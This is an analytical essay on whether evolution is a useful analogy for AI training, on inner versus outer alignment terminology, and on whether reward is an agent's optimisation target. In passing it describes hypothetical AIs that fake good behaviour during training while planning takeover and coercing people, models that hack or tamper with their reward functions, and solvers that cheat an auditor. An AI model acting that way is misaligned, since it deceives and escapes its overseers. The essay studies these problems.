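Pope returned to the subject about eight months later. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds the point about fresh learners that does most of the work. Taken together, the two posts argue as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on genomes. A genome does not specify what an adult will want. It specifies a learning process and reward circuitry, which produce wants only in combination with experience.
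2. Each generation starts learning afresh. Apart from what culture preserves, death erases what individuals have learned.
3. Gradient descent has no such intermediate step. It directly edits the parameters that produce a model's behaviour.
4. People alive today did not train in the ancestral environment and then move to the modern one. They are new learners who have had different experiences from the start.
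5. A fresh copy of a system, trained on different data, will naturally behave differently.
6. The gap between human behaviour and genetic fitness therefore says little about how a trained model will behave on new inputs.

An invented example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose reward equals sweetness. A forest offers fruit (sweetness 2, nourishment 2) and leaves (sweetness 0, nourishment 1). A town offers the same fruit, plus sweets (sweetness 3, nourishment −1). Two children with identical genes each try every food available, then form a lasting habit of eating the sweetest.

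| | Grew up in the forest, then moved to the town | Grew up in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Eats fruit | Eats sweets |
| Reward per meal in the town | 2 | 3 |
| Nourishment per meal in the town | 2 | −1 |

The child who moved corresponds to a trained model that meets new inputs, and this child eats well. The child who eats badly learned in the town from the beginning. In bilevel terms, selection tuned the genome, the upper-level variable, for one lower-level problem, and the child raised in the town faces a different one. The bad eating is a real failure, but it results from this change of problem rather than from a trained system failing to generalise.

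If the first child in the example had learned to eat anything sweet, the move would have caused the same harm. Pope's argument removes one piece of evidence that trained systems generalise badly, but it does not show that they generalise well. Pope says explicitly that looking at humans does not imply that inner alignment is easy.

The third step also does not hold for every network. The RL² networks started each new task with a blank memory, so their training was bilevel in much the same way as evolution, but ordinary training of a single network is not bilevel in this way.

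Pope's first post gives further reasons to learn from individual people rather than from the species. There are billions of people, with varied brains and upbringings, but humans evolved only once. Researchers can observe human learning and experiment on it today, but they know little about the selection pressures of the distant past. The brain also has far more adjustable parameters than the genome, which makes it more like a large neural network.

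A last reason is that evolution could not have made ancestral humans value inclusive genetic fitness. None of them had the concept, so none could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. Hubinger and colleagues made a related argument in 2019, that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, so a genome that made them pursue fitness would have had to encode a model of DNA. Food and pain need no such model because the senses detect them directly.

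Pope infers that human values should be easier to instil in an AI, because people tend to value things that are easy to form concepts of. Dai objects that many people value doing what is right, and that even professional philosophers disagree about what that means.

In a 2022 post, Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how training objectives relate to the values they produce: 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution and 36% for everything else, including economics and current machine learning. According to a later note on the post, the weights have shifted "quite a lot" towards results in machine learning. A recent commenter argues that 4% is too low because evolution produced minds of widely differing ability, whereas individual humans differ little, so evolution may be the better guide to what happens as AI systems become much more capable.

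### A billion updates per generation

The 2023 post is mainly about the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Supporters of this idea often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Pope explains that history with a calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears at death, but human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that leaves 120,000 updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

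On this account, humans leapt ahead because an enormous amount of learning stopped going to waste. AI developers have no comparable waste to end, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to search slowly through millions of learners that they then delete.

Pope compares this with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for finding starting weights from which a network can learn each new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Its inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop, far less than a billion times. A follow-up study, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed.

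The result is only a rough order of magnitude, because the billion is a count of updates and doesn't measure how much is learned from each one. One critic also disputes the biology, pointing out that many animals pass on information outside their genes, through parental teaching, inherited microbes or structures such as beaver dams, so solutions to the supposed bottleneck are common. Pope replies that in other species these channels are full, so they give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture keeps accumulating.

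### What Pope meant by "inner loss function"

Pope lists three things an AI developer would have to do to reproduce the human leap by the same mechanism:

1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose "inner loss function" does not mention human values
2. give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer optimizer
3. let it run without supervision or correction.

A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* read the first condition as a claim about an AI's final goals and objected that it was too strong. The commenter argued that an AI could care about human values to some extent and still be dangerous. To be safe, it would have to value them enough not to take over, and still value them that much after reflecting on its goals.

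Pope answered that the phrase did not refer to an agent's values at all. It meant the mixture of prediction errors and rewards that the brain's learning process works to improve. The nearest AI equivalent would be a procedure like this:

1. Create a group of models with random starting weights.
2. Train them on a reward function F.
3. Score the trained models on a separate criterion, C.
4. Change F so that the next group will score better on C, then start again.

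This is an explicit search for a reward, like the one Singh and colleagues ran for their hungry agents. Here F, the lower-level objective, stands for human reward signals, and C for genetic fitness. Pope's condition concerns how F relates to C. If F rewards only things that happened to accompany high C in one environment, models trained on the same F in another environment may score badly on C.

Pope also explains why evolution would produce such an F. An organism can't observe its own inclusive fitness, and many of its descendants appear long after the actions that led to them. A reward for having descendants would therefore come too rarely and too late for the organism to learn from it, whereas a reward for sex comes immediately. This is reward shaping, like the extra rewards that practitioners add when the main reward is sparse.

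The same misunderstanding affected the term "inner optimizer". In a later discussion, Pope explained that it meant the brain's basic learning process, and that its closest counterpart in AI is the training process, including the data and the architecture, rather than the trained model. Pope's inner optimizer in humans therefore corresponds to what Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer in AI.

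| In humans | Counterpart in the usual analogy | Counterpart in Pope's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | A search over ways of training models |
| The brain's learning process | Part of the trained model | Gradient descent |
| Reward signals | Part of the trained model | The training loss or reward |
| A person's values | The trained model's goals | The trained model's goals |

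Only the last row is the same in both columns. Someone using the middle column will take "the inner loss function does not mention human values" to describe a hostile AI, while someone using the right-hand column will take it to describe a developer who chose a poor reward.

### Whether the second level matters

Clearing up the terms did not settle the disagreement. The commenter held that bad generalisation doesn't depend on having two levels. Many curves can pass through the same set of points, and a learner's inductive bias determines which one it returns. Complicated data contain many proxies that match the intended goal in training but differ from it elsewhere. Most of the functions that fit will therefore generalise badly, and selection will return one of those unless its bias happens to favour functions that generalise well. On this view, evolution and gradient descent are both instances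 of the same general problem.

Pope agreed that selection acting directly on behaviour would be much like gradient descent, which repeated random search approximates. But evolution does not act directly on behaviour. Changing a gene alters a newborn's tendency to learn, while changing a network's weights alters what the network does. Pope thought this explained most of the difference in results. The commenter accepted that the two processes will generalise differently but saw no reason to expect the network's bias to be the benign one.

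The experiments on goal misgeneralisation support the commenter's main point, since the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from ordinary training on a correct reward, with no outer search over learners. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that bad generalisation is the default. The number of functions that fit the data is weak evidence for this unless one also knows which of them training tends to produce, and in CoinRun a few unusual levels made a large difference. Since these experiments show the problem directly in neural networks, the argument no longer needs evolution as evidence.

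The commenter also rejected the other two conditions. A model might learn within a single conversation much faster than gradient descent changes its weights, so corrections would come too late. It might also act strategically to make the corrections ineffective. Pope replied that learning from a prompt and learning by gradient descent are comparable in speed. Pope also said that developers can check and correct a model as often as they like, whereas evolution never intervenes in a person's life to correct a harmful habit.

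### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, also challenged the three conditions. He argued that an inner optimizer will have the same effects whether or not anyone creates it deliberately. In his view, it does not need a billionfold advantage either. It only has to be better at the relevant tasks and too strong for the outer optimizer to control.

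Mowshowitz adds that reproduction constantly constrains human culture. For example, religious communities that forbade their members to have children limited their own growth. This kind of selection has become less effective as cultural change has sped up. Partial supervision can thus fail when the thing it supervises changes faster than the supervision does.

Pope replied that the list was meant to describe only what would produce a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution, not every route to misalignment. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read the claim too broadly, but was still puzzled about why the parallel had to be so close.

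The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that since that history would have been reassuring about AI, the actual one must be at least slightly worrying.

How much human history should raise someone's estimate of a general tendency towards sharp left turns depends on how surprising that history would be without one. Suppose someone gives such a tendency a 50% chance, and thinks it would certainly have produced the history we see. If the same history had only a 10% chance without the tendency, that person's estimate should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If it had a 95% chance anyway, the estimate should rise only to about 51%. Pope takes the second view, because he thinks the waste of learning, and the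 way culture ended that waste, already explain what happened. Mowshowitz agrees that evolution would be useless as evidence if its result were that predictable, but doubts that it was.

Mowshowitz's best point, about the fresh learners, is that an AI's values will depend on the details of its training if a person's do, and developers keep training new models on new data with new methods. He asks why this should reassure anyone. Pope finds the objection baffling, because an AI's alignment could hardly come from anything except its training.

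Both can be right, because Pope's argument shows that human history is poor evidence about how a finished model handles new inputs but fair evidence about reusing a reward. A developer might find a reward that produces good models on this year's tasks, then use it to train next year's models on different tasks. Evolution similarly reused a reward when the forest became a town. However, developers can notice the change and revise the reward, while evolution revises it only over many generations.

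### Byrnes's steered optimizers

Before Pope wrote either post, Steven Byrnes had described another way to build an AI with two layers. Programmers write the inner layer themselves, as an algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts. While it runs, a second component calculates rewards and sends them to it. Byrnes calls this a steered optimizer and compares it with the search over algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

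| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Base layer | Runs the inner layer, scores it and edits its algorithm | Watches the inner layer as it runs and sends it rewards or other signals |
| Inner layer | Any algorithm that the search finds | A learning and planning algorithm that people wrote |
| Can people understand the inner layer? | Not without special tools | At first, but less and less as it learns |
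| Its objective | Unknown, and it may not have one | Goals it forms from the rewards, unknown at any given moment |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | One or a few |

Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like a steered optimizer. The neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, does most of the learning and planning, and older structures beneath it supply rewards. If a new food tastes wonderful, you acquire a new goal and may later cross town to buy that food again. Evolution searched over designs for the whole brain, so humans fit both columns.

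In a steered optimizer, outer alignment means that the reward formula matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means that the learner's goals match that formula. Byrnes's example of an inner failure is a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. This person understands how the reward would change their goals and avoids it to keep their current ones.

The example also shows that writing the inner algorithm by hand doesn't determine what it will pursue. Programmers might want to put the goal in the code, but a learner that builds its model of the world from scratch has no concept of, say, a paperclip until it has run for some time.

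Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that AI with human-level general abilities will probably not come from an evolution-like process. Such a process would have three features: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner one is intelligent on its own once the search has finished. Byrnes expects at most two of these to hold. He instead compares the genome to program code, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model, with engineers taking the place of evolution.

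One of Byrnes's reasons is that automated search suits algorithms that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run. Byrnes also wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. The DiscoRL project has since used automated search to find a learning algorithm, so that premise is no longer safe. However, people still designed the search and the agents it trained, so the project differs from evolution producing a brain from nothing.

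Byrnes's conclusion is narrower than Pope's. It is about how people will build advanced AI, and Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems however they build it.

### Firms, games and pain

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the bilevel picture of evolution for a different purpose in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes many systems as having a slow "outer" loss that is always right and a fast "inner" loss that may be wrong. A company can judge its staff by any internal measure, such as the number of daily users, but if the measure is bad, the company eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy alone would provide far too little information to learn from, because it gives a single yes or no about billions of decisions. The internal measures make learning possible, and bankruptcy removes the companies that chose them badly.

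DeepMind's Quake III agents worked the same way. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events during a match, such as capturing a flag. An outer process ranked 30 agents by matches won, then replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and other settings. This process would eventually replace an agent that collected points but lost matches.

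Gwern, like Pope, therefore uses "inner loss" to mean a reward that drives learning. Whether a loss counts as inner or outer depends on what it is compared with, as the essay's discussion of pain shows. People who cannot feel pain injure themselves constantly, and researchers once made gloves and socks that warned such patients of heat or pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again. Gwern concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and impossible to turn off, because it is a check on a person's plans. The essay therefore classes pain as an outer loss in relation to those plans. Under Pope's definition, pain is part of the inner loss function because it belongs to the brain's reward circuitry, which is inner in relation to natural selection.

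Gwern's picture is more hopeful than the usual analogy because the outer loss eventually corrects the inner one. But the outer loss does this by eliminating the firms, agents or lineages that went wrong. That is acceptable when there are many of them and each can do only limited harm. Dai doubted that this condition would hold for advanced AI.

### The analogy after reasoning models

The analogy is still in use. Hanada's text from November 2026 presents it without qualification. Pope has continued to reject it, citing the many specific differences between evolution and machine learning.

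*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) recounts a later version of the analogy, in which Byrnes suggests replacing evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. This version is worth keeping because it doesn't depend on how similar natural selection is to gradient descent. It draws attention to the third of Pope's conditions, a learner that keeps changing while nobody is there to correct it.

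A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raised again the question of how closely AI training resembles evolution, asking whether language models that reason through hard problems in very long chains of thought come close to meeting Pope's conditions. The chain of thought would correspond to a lifetime of learning, and the training that follows would correspond to a single step of evolution.

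Another commenter saw two differences between training and evolution. Training can respond to what a model wrote in its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot pass an organism's experiences to its offspring through genes. A model also does not return to a blank state after each chain of reasoning, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values. The first difference depends on what developers choose to reward. If they reward only the final answer, or if models come to reason in a form that people cannot read, training will use less information than the text of the reasoning could provide.

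## Errors that follow from treating the terms as the same

The argument over Pope's "inner loss function" began when a reader mistook a remark about a reward signal for a claim about an AI's final goals. Similar mistakes can happen wherever bilevel optimisation and alignment are discussed together, because a statement that is true of nested optimisation problems may be false of goals.

### How often people merge the terms

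Published work seems rarely to equate the two pairs of terms outright. The closest example is the work on X-ray classifiers by Autor and colleagues. They liken their inner and outer problems to those of Hubinger and colleagues, but define the outer problem as learning "given the transformation inherent in the inner alignment problem". This places one problem inside the other, as in bilevel optimisation but not in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definitions.

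The beginners' explainer *Mesa-optimization* also comes close to treating the terms as the same when it ties the outer alignment problem to gradient descent, which can work perfectly even when the objective is badly chosen.

Surveys tend to keep to one vocabulary. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, sort the field's methods into outer and inner alignment, following the 2019 definitions. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes bilevel methods in terms of leaders and followers. Leike deliberately uses both vocabularies in *What is inner alignment?*, but he defines each term.

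Confusion over the terms within alignment research is better documented. *Levels of goals and alignment* recounts how its author heard people describe cases of inner misalignment, wondered how they knew that a mesa-optimizer was present, and found out only much later that they had meant something else. The post lists two kinds of inner alignment, one for any learned goal and one for mesa-optimizers.

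Nobody appears to have measured how practitioners or university courses use the terms, so the evidence for most of the following errors is a few loosely worded sentences. Some of the errors are easy to make but hard to find in print.

### Mistaking a useful difference for misalignment

Alignment researchers treat a difference between two objectives as the problem to solve. Someone who treats bilevel optimisation the same way will wrongly conclude that the upper-level and lower-level objectives should match.

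*ARCANE* comes close to this conclusion when it describes the fundamental goal of alignment research as reducing the gap between the workers' proxy reward and people's utility. Its own bilevel problem does not require this.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) correctly describes the relation, in which the person overseeing training cares about the rewards only for the behaviour they induce. In its main example, an AI solver does a task and may misbehave, and an AI auditor decides whether to check it. Checking uses resources, so the best outcome for the overseer is that the solver behaves well and the auditor does not check.

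Some invented numbers show why the auditor's reward should differ from the overseer's own value. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to the overseer:

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves | 8 | 10 |
| Solver cheats | 5 | 0 |

Suppose also that the auditor's reward matches this table. If the solver cheats with probability p, the auditor's average reward is 8(1 − p) + 5p for checking and 10(1 − p) for not checking. The two are equal when p = 2/7, or about 29%. This is the equilibrium, because at any higher rate the auditor would always check and the solver would do better not to cheat, while at any lower rate the auditor would never check and the solver would do better to cheat.

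Adding a bonus of 13 to the auditor's reward for each cheat it catches makes that reward far larger than the catch is worth, but it lowers the equilibrium rate of cheating to 10%. If the solver gains as much from a successful cheat as it loses from a failed one, the auditor checks half the time with or without the bonus, and the bonus raises the overseer's average value from about 7.1 to 8.35.

The definitions in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* allow the same freedom. The leader has a model of the user's preferences but may give the training procedure any other reward model.

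Excusing every difference would be just as wrong. Gauthier and colleagues describe policies that exploit flaws in a reward model, scoring highly without doing what people want. Telling a useful difference from a harmful one requires looking at the behaviour. A difference is useful if it leads to behaviour that scores better on the upper-level objective in the situations where people will use the system.

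### Taking a solved bilevel problem as a guarantee

The upper level scores the lower level's solution, so solving a bilevel problem yields a policy that does well by the designer's criterion. A policy can do well by that criterion without having adopted it as its goal, so solving the problem does not show that the policy is inner aligned.

It is hard to find anyone who states this inference outright. Chakraborty and colleagues come closest when they describe an upper level that "tests for alignment", but they assume that the lower level has reached its optimum. Such a test covers how the policy behaves in the training environment, where policies with different goals can behave identically.

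*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) puts quotation marks in the upper-level objective to show that the problem is ambiguous when the lower level has several best solutions. A modeller can remove the ambiguity by stipulating which of these solutions the follower picks, but doing so has no effect on which network training will return.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski recounts a conversation with another researcher, who had proposed shaping a mesa-optimizer's objective coarsely early in training, for instance towards cooperation or away from risk, because precise control seemed too difficult. Demski replied that, without a formal connection between the training objective and the mesa-objective, researchers can guarantee little about even the coarse features.

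The levels of a bilevel problem are formally connected, because w minimises f by definition. From this connection we can infer how well the network scores, but not which mesa-objective, if any, produced the score.

### Assuming that a model pursues its loss

The phrase "w minimises f" is easy to misread as saying that w pursues f. In the example of the manager and the worker, the worker pursued f, and w was just the amount delivered. When a bilevel problem describes training, the training algorithm corresponds to the worker and the network to the amount delivered. Saying that the network minimises the loss then means that no other network has a lower loss, not that this network is trying to reduce its loss.

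*Institutional AI* (2026) blurs this difference. It describes the inner alignment problem as uncertainty about whether "the objective that the transformer optimizes during training" is the base objective or a mesa-objective. During training, gradient descent optimises the base objective by changing the transformer, which may or may not be optimising an objective of its own.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner cites a standard textbook that defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and admits having believed, even after a doctorate on the theory, that trained agents do this.

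Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The argument that training will not usually produce one starts from how reward enters the calculation. In the simplest policy gradient method, each update is

new θ = old θ + η × R × (gradient of log π_θ(a | s))

Here a is the action that the agent took in situation s, and R is the return that followed. The gradient points towards parameters that make the action more likely. Suppose a policy picks action A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and action B otherwise, where z is its only parameter and starts at 0. The gradient after choosing A is ½. With η = 1, a return of 1 raises z to 0.5 and the probability of A from 50% to 62%. A return of 2 would instead raise z to 1 and the probability to 73%. The return controls the size of the update, but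 the policy never receives it as an input.

Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The reward arrives after the robot has recognised rubbish and picked it up, so the update strengthens the parts of the network that do those things. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so no update has strengthened a plan to press it. Once the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would change its goals and leave the rubbish on the floor.

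Turner uses a case like the red doors to argue that selecting agents for earning reward equally selects them for whatever always accompanies it in training. We therefore can't infer from selection alone that an agent will care about reward rather than what accompanies it.

Some algorithms also provably find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much reward each situation can lead to. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enormous reward, the algorithm would raise the values of the situations leading to the drug, until the agent set off to get it. Turner answers that these proofs depend on conditions that fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

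### Replies to Turner's argument

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms. Critics point to AlphaZero, which plans its moves in board games. It is natural to call reward the target of an agent that plans by searching for the most reward. Their objection holds for such agents, but only because the designers built the reward into the planning.

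The RL² networks are an intermediate case. They receive past rewards as inputs, so Turner's description of the update is not enough to determine what they pursue.

Another commenter objected to the title because it implies that there is only one optimisation target. The algorithm has a target, and the policy it produces may have a different one. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting are clearly separate only when training stops before deployment. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once. Once the two targets are separated, the textbook definition fairly describes what the algorithm does, and the error is in applying it to the trained policy.

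The most common reply now is that language models clearly do pursue reward, because they cheat to get it. Turner answers that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model may write the expected answers into its program so the tests pass, or it may try to increase the recorded reward for its own sake, for example by editing the reward function. Nearly all the known cases are the first type, and a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would behave the same way. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a Claude model to change its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

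That result is good evidence that the model seldom tampered, but weaker evidence about its motives, since a model could be motivated by reward and still not tamper with the code. Turner accepts that nobody knows how to reliably test why a model acts as it does. Even when a model writes about getting "higher reward", the phrase may just mean doing well.

Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that agents would learn about reward too late in training for it to become their main goal. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

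The criticism of the inference still holds despite these concessions. Training a model on a loss does not by itself make the model pursue that loss, although a particular model might come to do so.

### Equating inner alignment with a training optimum

In ordinary machine learning, the obvious question about the lower level is whether training has found the lowest loss. A reader who takes "inner alignment" to mean that the inner problem is solved will therefore think training succeeded.

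Autor and colleagues' term "internal alignment" does have roughly this meaning. Their test of it is the comparison between a network trained on a weighted loss and one trained on an ordinary loss, whose predictions they then convert to suit the weights. If q is the predicted probability of pneumonia, the 99-to-1 weighting converts it to

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A probability of 5% becomes about 84%. If the converted predictions have a lower weighted loss than those of the network trained on it, training on the weighted loss has failed the test. This happened on average in every application:

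| Class given extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after conversion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (everyday images) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (everyday images) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In all applications except infiltration, the worst of five runs with conversion beat the best of five runs with weighted training. Performance on the designers' measure, which counts correct final decisions, improved less. It rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for infiltration.

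This usage is consistent, and the test is useful, because it detects a training shortfall without anyone having to know the lowest possible loss. It has little to do with inner alignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it, which compares the loss with a goal inside the model. Either condition can hold without the other:

| | Training reaches the highest reward | Training falls short |
|---|---|---|
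| Goal matches the reward | Seeks doors and always finds them | Seeks doors but sometimes gets lost |
| Goal differs from the reward | Seeks red things, in mazes where only doors are red | Seeks red things but sometimes gets lost |

The table's columns differ in internal alignment and its rows differ in inner alignment. An X-ray classifier that doesn't run a search belongs in neither row, but it can still pass or fail Autor and colleagues' test. The difference between the columns matters only under Wentworth's definition of inner alignment, not under the competing ones.

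The two pairs of terms in their paper also do not correspond to each other. Weighting gives the network the right incentive to convert probabilities into predictions, which they call the inner alignment problem, but weakens its incentive to learn those probabilities, which they call the outer problem. The failure of internal alignment therefore comes from the outer problem. A reader who treats "internal" and "inner" as synonyms will wrongly look for the fault in the inner problem.

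### Assigning each failure to one level

An alignment failure doesn't have to be either inner or outer. Many people still ask which one it is, just as it seems natural to ask which of the two levels went wrong in a bilevel problem.

Rohin Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz on this. In the first scenario, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Programmers merge each pull request they judge useful, and the AI receives a reward. During training, their judgments are always correct. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

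The second scenario has the same training and the same correct judgements, but the AI had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. As Shah points out, the second scenario is the first with more information. Anyone who is sure the second is inner should call the first inner or ambiguous.

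Shah suggests several explanations. People may say "outer" when a description concerns the training process and "inner" when it concerns the model's thinking, although most failures involve both. They may reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. They may also have assumed that the first description included everything important, and therefore that its AI was not deceptive. One commenter defended the split as a best guess, because the first scenario is ambiguous but more likely to result from a poor reward. Shah doubts that this explains most of the answers.

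The quiz was informal, and Shah reports no exact counts. The participants also soon changed their minds after discussing it, so the quiz shows that experts' quick judgements are unreliable, not that experts are confused after careful thought.

Even when every fact is known, the first scenario has no single correct label if one compares objectives. If the reward is for code that a programmer judges useful, the print statements would not earn it, so the failure is inner. If the reward is for getting a programmer to click "merge", the farms earn a great deal of it, so the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit all the rewards the developers gave in training. They differ only about rewards in a situation that never arose during training, and, as a commenter noted, such hypothetical rewards cannot have influenced the model.

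Whether a failure counts as inner or outer misalignment also depends on how one divides responsibility between the reward and the rest of training. If a system has a narrow task, developers may feel that a reward for correct work is complete and that the rest of training should keep the system from kidnapping anyone. But a reward that ignores kidnapping looks incomplete for a system that can act anywhere in the world.

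Bilevel optimisation does not sort these cases any better. The farms get built even if both levels are solved, meaning that training found the best policy for the reward and the designers chose the best reward by their own tests.

### Whether to keep the words

Turner would drop the division between inner and outer alignment in most situations. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticises a three-step plan: write a loss function that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it.

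Turner first objects that an AI that aims for a high grade isn't aiming for what the grade measures. Suppose developers want diamonds and train an AI to find plans that an expert would expect to produce many diamonds. If training succeeds completely, the AI aims for high estimates from the expert, and misleading the expert may be the easiest way to get them. Turner is 95% confident that every such grading procedure will have inputs that fool it.

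The essay also argues that a loss doesn't have to resemble the goal. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake. Experiments in reward design support this point. The best reward for the hungry agent in the grid world penalised thirst, although thirst did not count towards the agent's fitness.

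Turner argues that human values did not arise through inner alignment. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends is not maximising the activity of the brain's reward circuits. If caring about friends is an inner alignment failure with respect to those circuits, then every human value we know of came from such failures.

This is a strong case against requiring an exact match at both steps, but a weaker one against the terms themselves, which can also describe partial matches. Turner says that the criticism does not apply equally to every version of the division. Dropping the division would also leave the main difficulty unsolved. Turner describes the central problem as predicting how rewards shape what happens inside a network, which is close to the missing connection that Demski described.

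Shah recommends that researchers stop sorting failures as inner or outer and use the division, if at all, to structure a plan. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, mostly uses it to plan in two steps, first finding an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that adopts it. Which work belongs to each step still depends on the plan. If developers decide that good feedback should reward only useful code written for the right reasons, detecting deception becomes part of giving good feedback, and so part of outer alignment. Shah would avoid the words even here, because they mislead people, and would instead discuss the quality of feedback, the range of training data and the information the model has that its overseers lack.

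Separating plans from threats is useful in practice. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* notes that AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned, addresses the threat of inner misalignment without solving inner alignment.

Byrnes reserves the terms "inner" and "outer" for agents that predict the results of possible plans, rate them with a learned value function, and receive rewards that depend only on their outward behaviour. An outer failure occurs when such an agent is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure occurs when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Both of Shah's scenarios are then inner failures, because the programmers never rewarded bad code in training. These definitions give consistent answers and don't depend on hypothetical rewards. However, Byrnes agrees that the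 division stops being meaningful if developers also reward or penalise what the AI is thinking.

Hubinger has defended the 2019 definitions as fairly precise, while acknowledging that people, Hubinger included, began to use the terms for models that are not optimizers. Under the original definitions, Hubinger and colleagues point out, developers might not need to solve the inner alignment problem if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. This option is easy to miss if "inner alignment" covers every failure to generalise, because preventing mesa-optimizers would then leave much of the problem unsolved.

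The original sense is the most useful for comparisons with bilevel optimisation because it specifies two objectives and where each one is. Shah's more direct descriptions work better for reporting what a system has done, because applying the original sense requires knowledge of the system's internals that people rarely have.

Laboratories have moved in that direction. In its April 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind divides the sources of misalignment into specification gaming, where the AI exploits a flaw in the objective or feedback it was given, and goal misgeneralisation. In its November 2025 work on coding environments, Anthropic describes reward hacking and sabotage. None of these terms suggests that one problem is nested inside another.

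These terms are also ambiguous, as the dispute over "reward hacking" showed. Shah's first scenario is still hard to label. The AI has misgeneralised if the specification was the programmers' honest judgement, but it has gamed the specification if that was the click on "merge". Anyone who reports such a case still has to state which of the two the developers meant to reward.
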